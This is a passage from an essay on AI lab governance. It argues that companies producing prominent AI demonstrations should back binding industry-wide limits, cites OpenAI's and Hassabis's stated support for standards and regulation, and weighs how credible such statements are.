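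One company's restraint does little if the others carry on, so a demonstrator may also have a duty to support limits that bind everyone. Both companies behind the best-known demonstrations now say they favour something similar. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposes that the leading laboratories agree on standards for testing whether people can keep AI under control, and compares them to building codes and fire standards. In its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI also wrote that its goals "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and wants "smart regulation" that can keep up with the technology.

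A demonstrator doesn't necessarily owe more than the rivals who raced, but their duties and blame don't reduce its own. It is also often the company best placed to start slowing down, because a leader that offers to do so gives up something its competitors want.

A company that says it supports joint limits gives up nothing until its competitors agree to them, so such statements are weak evidence that it is doing its part. It would be better evidence if the company offered to delay a specific model for a set time and said what it would need from its competitors in return.
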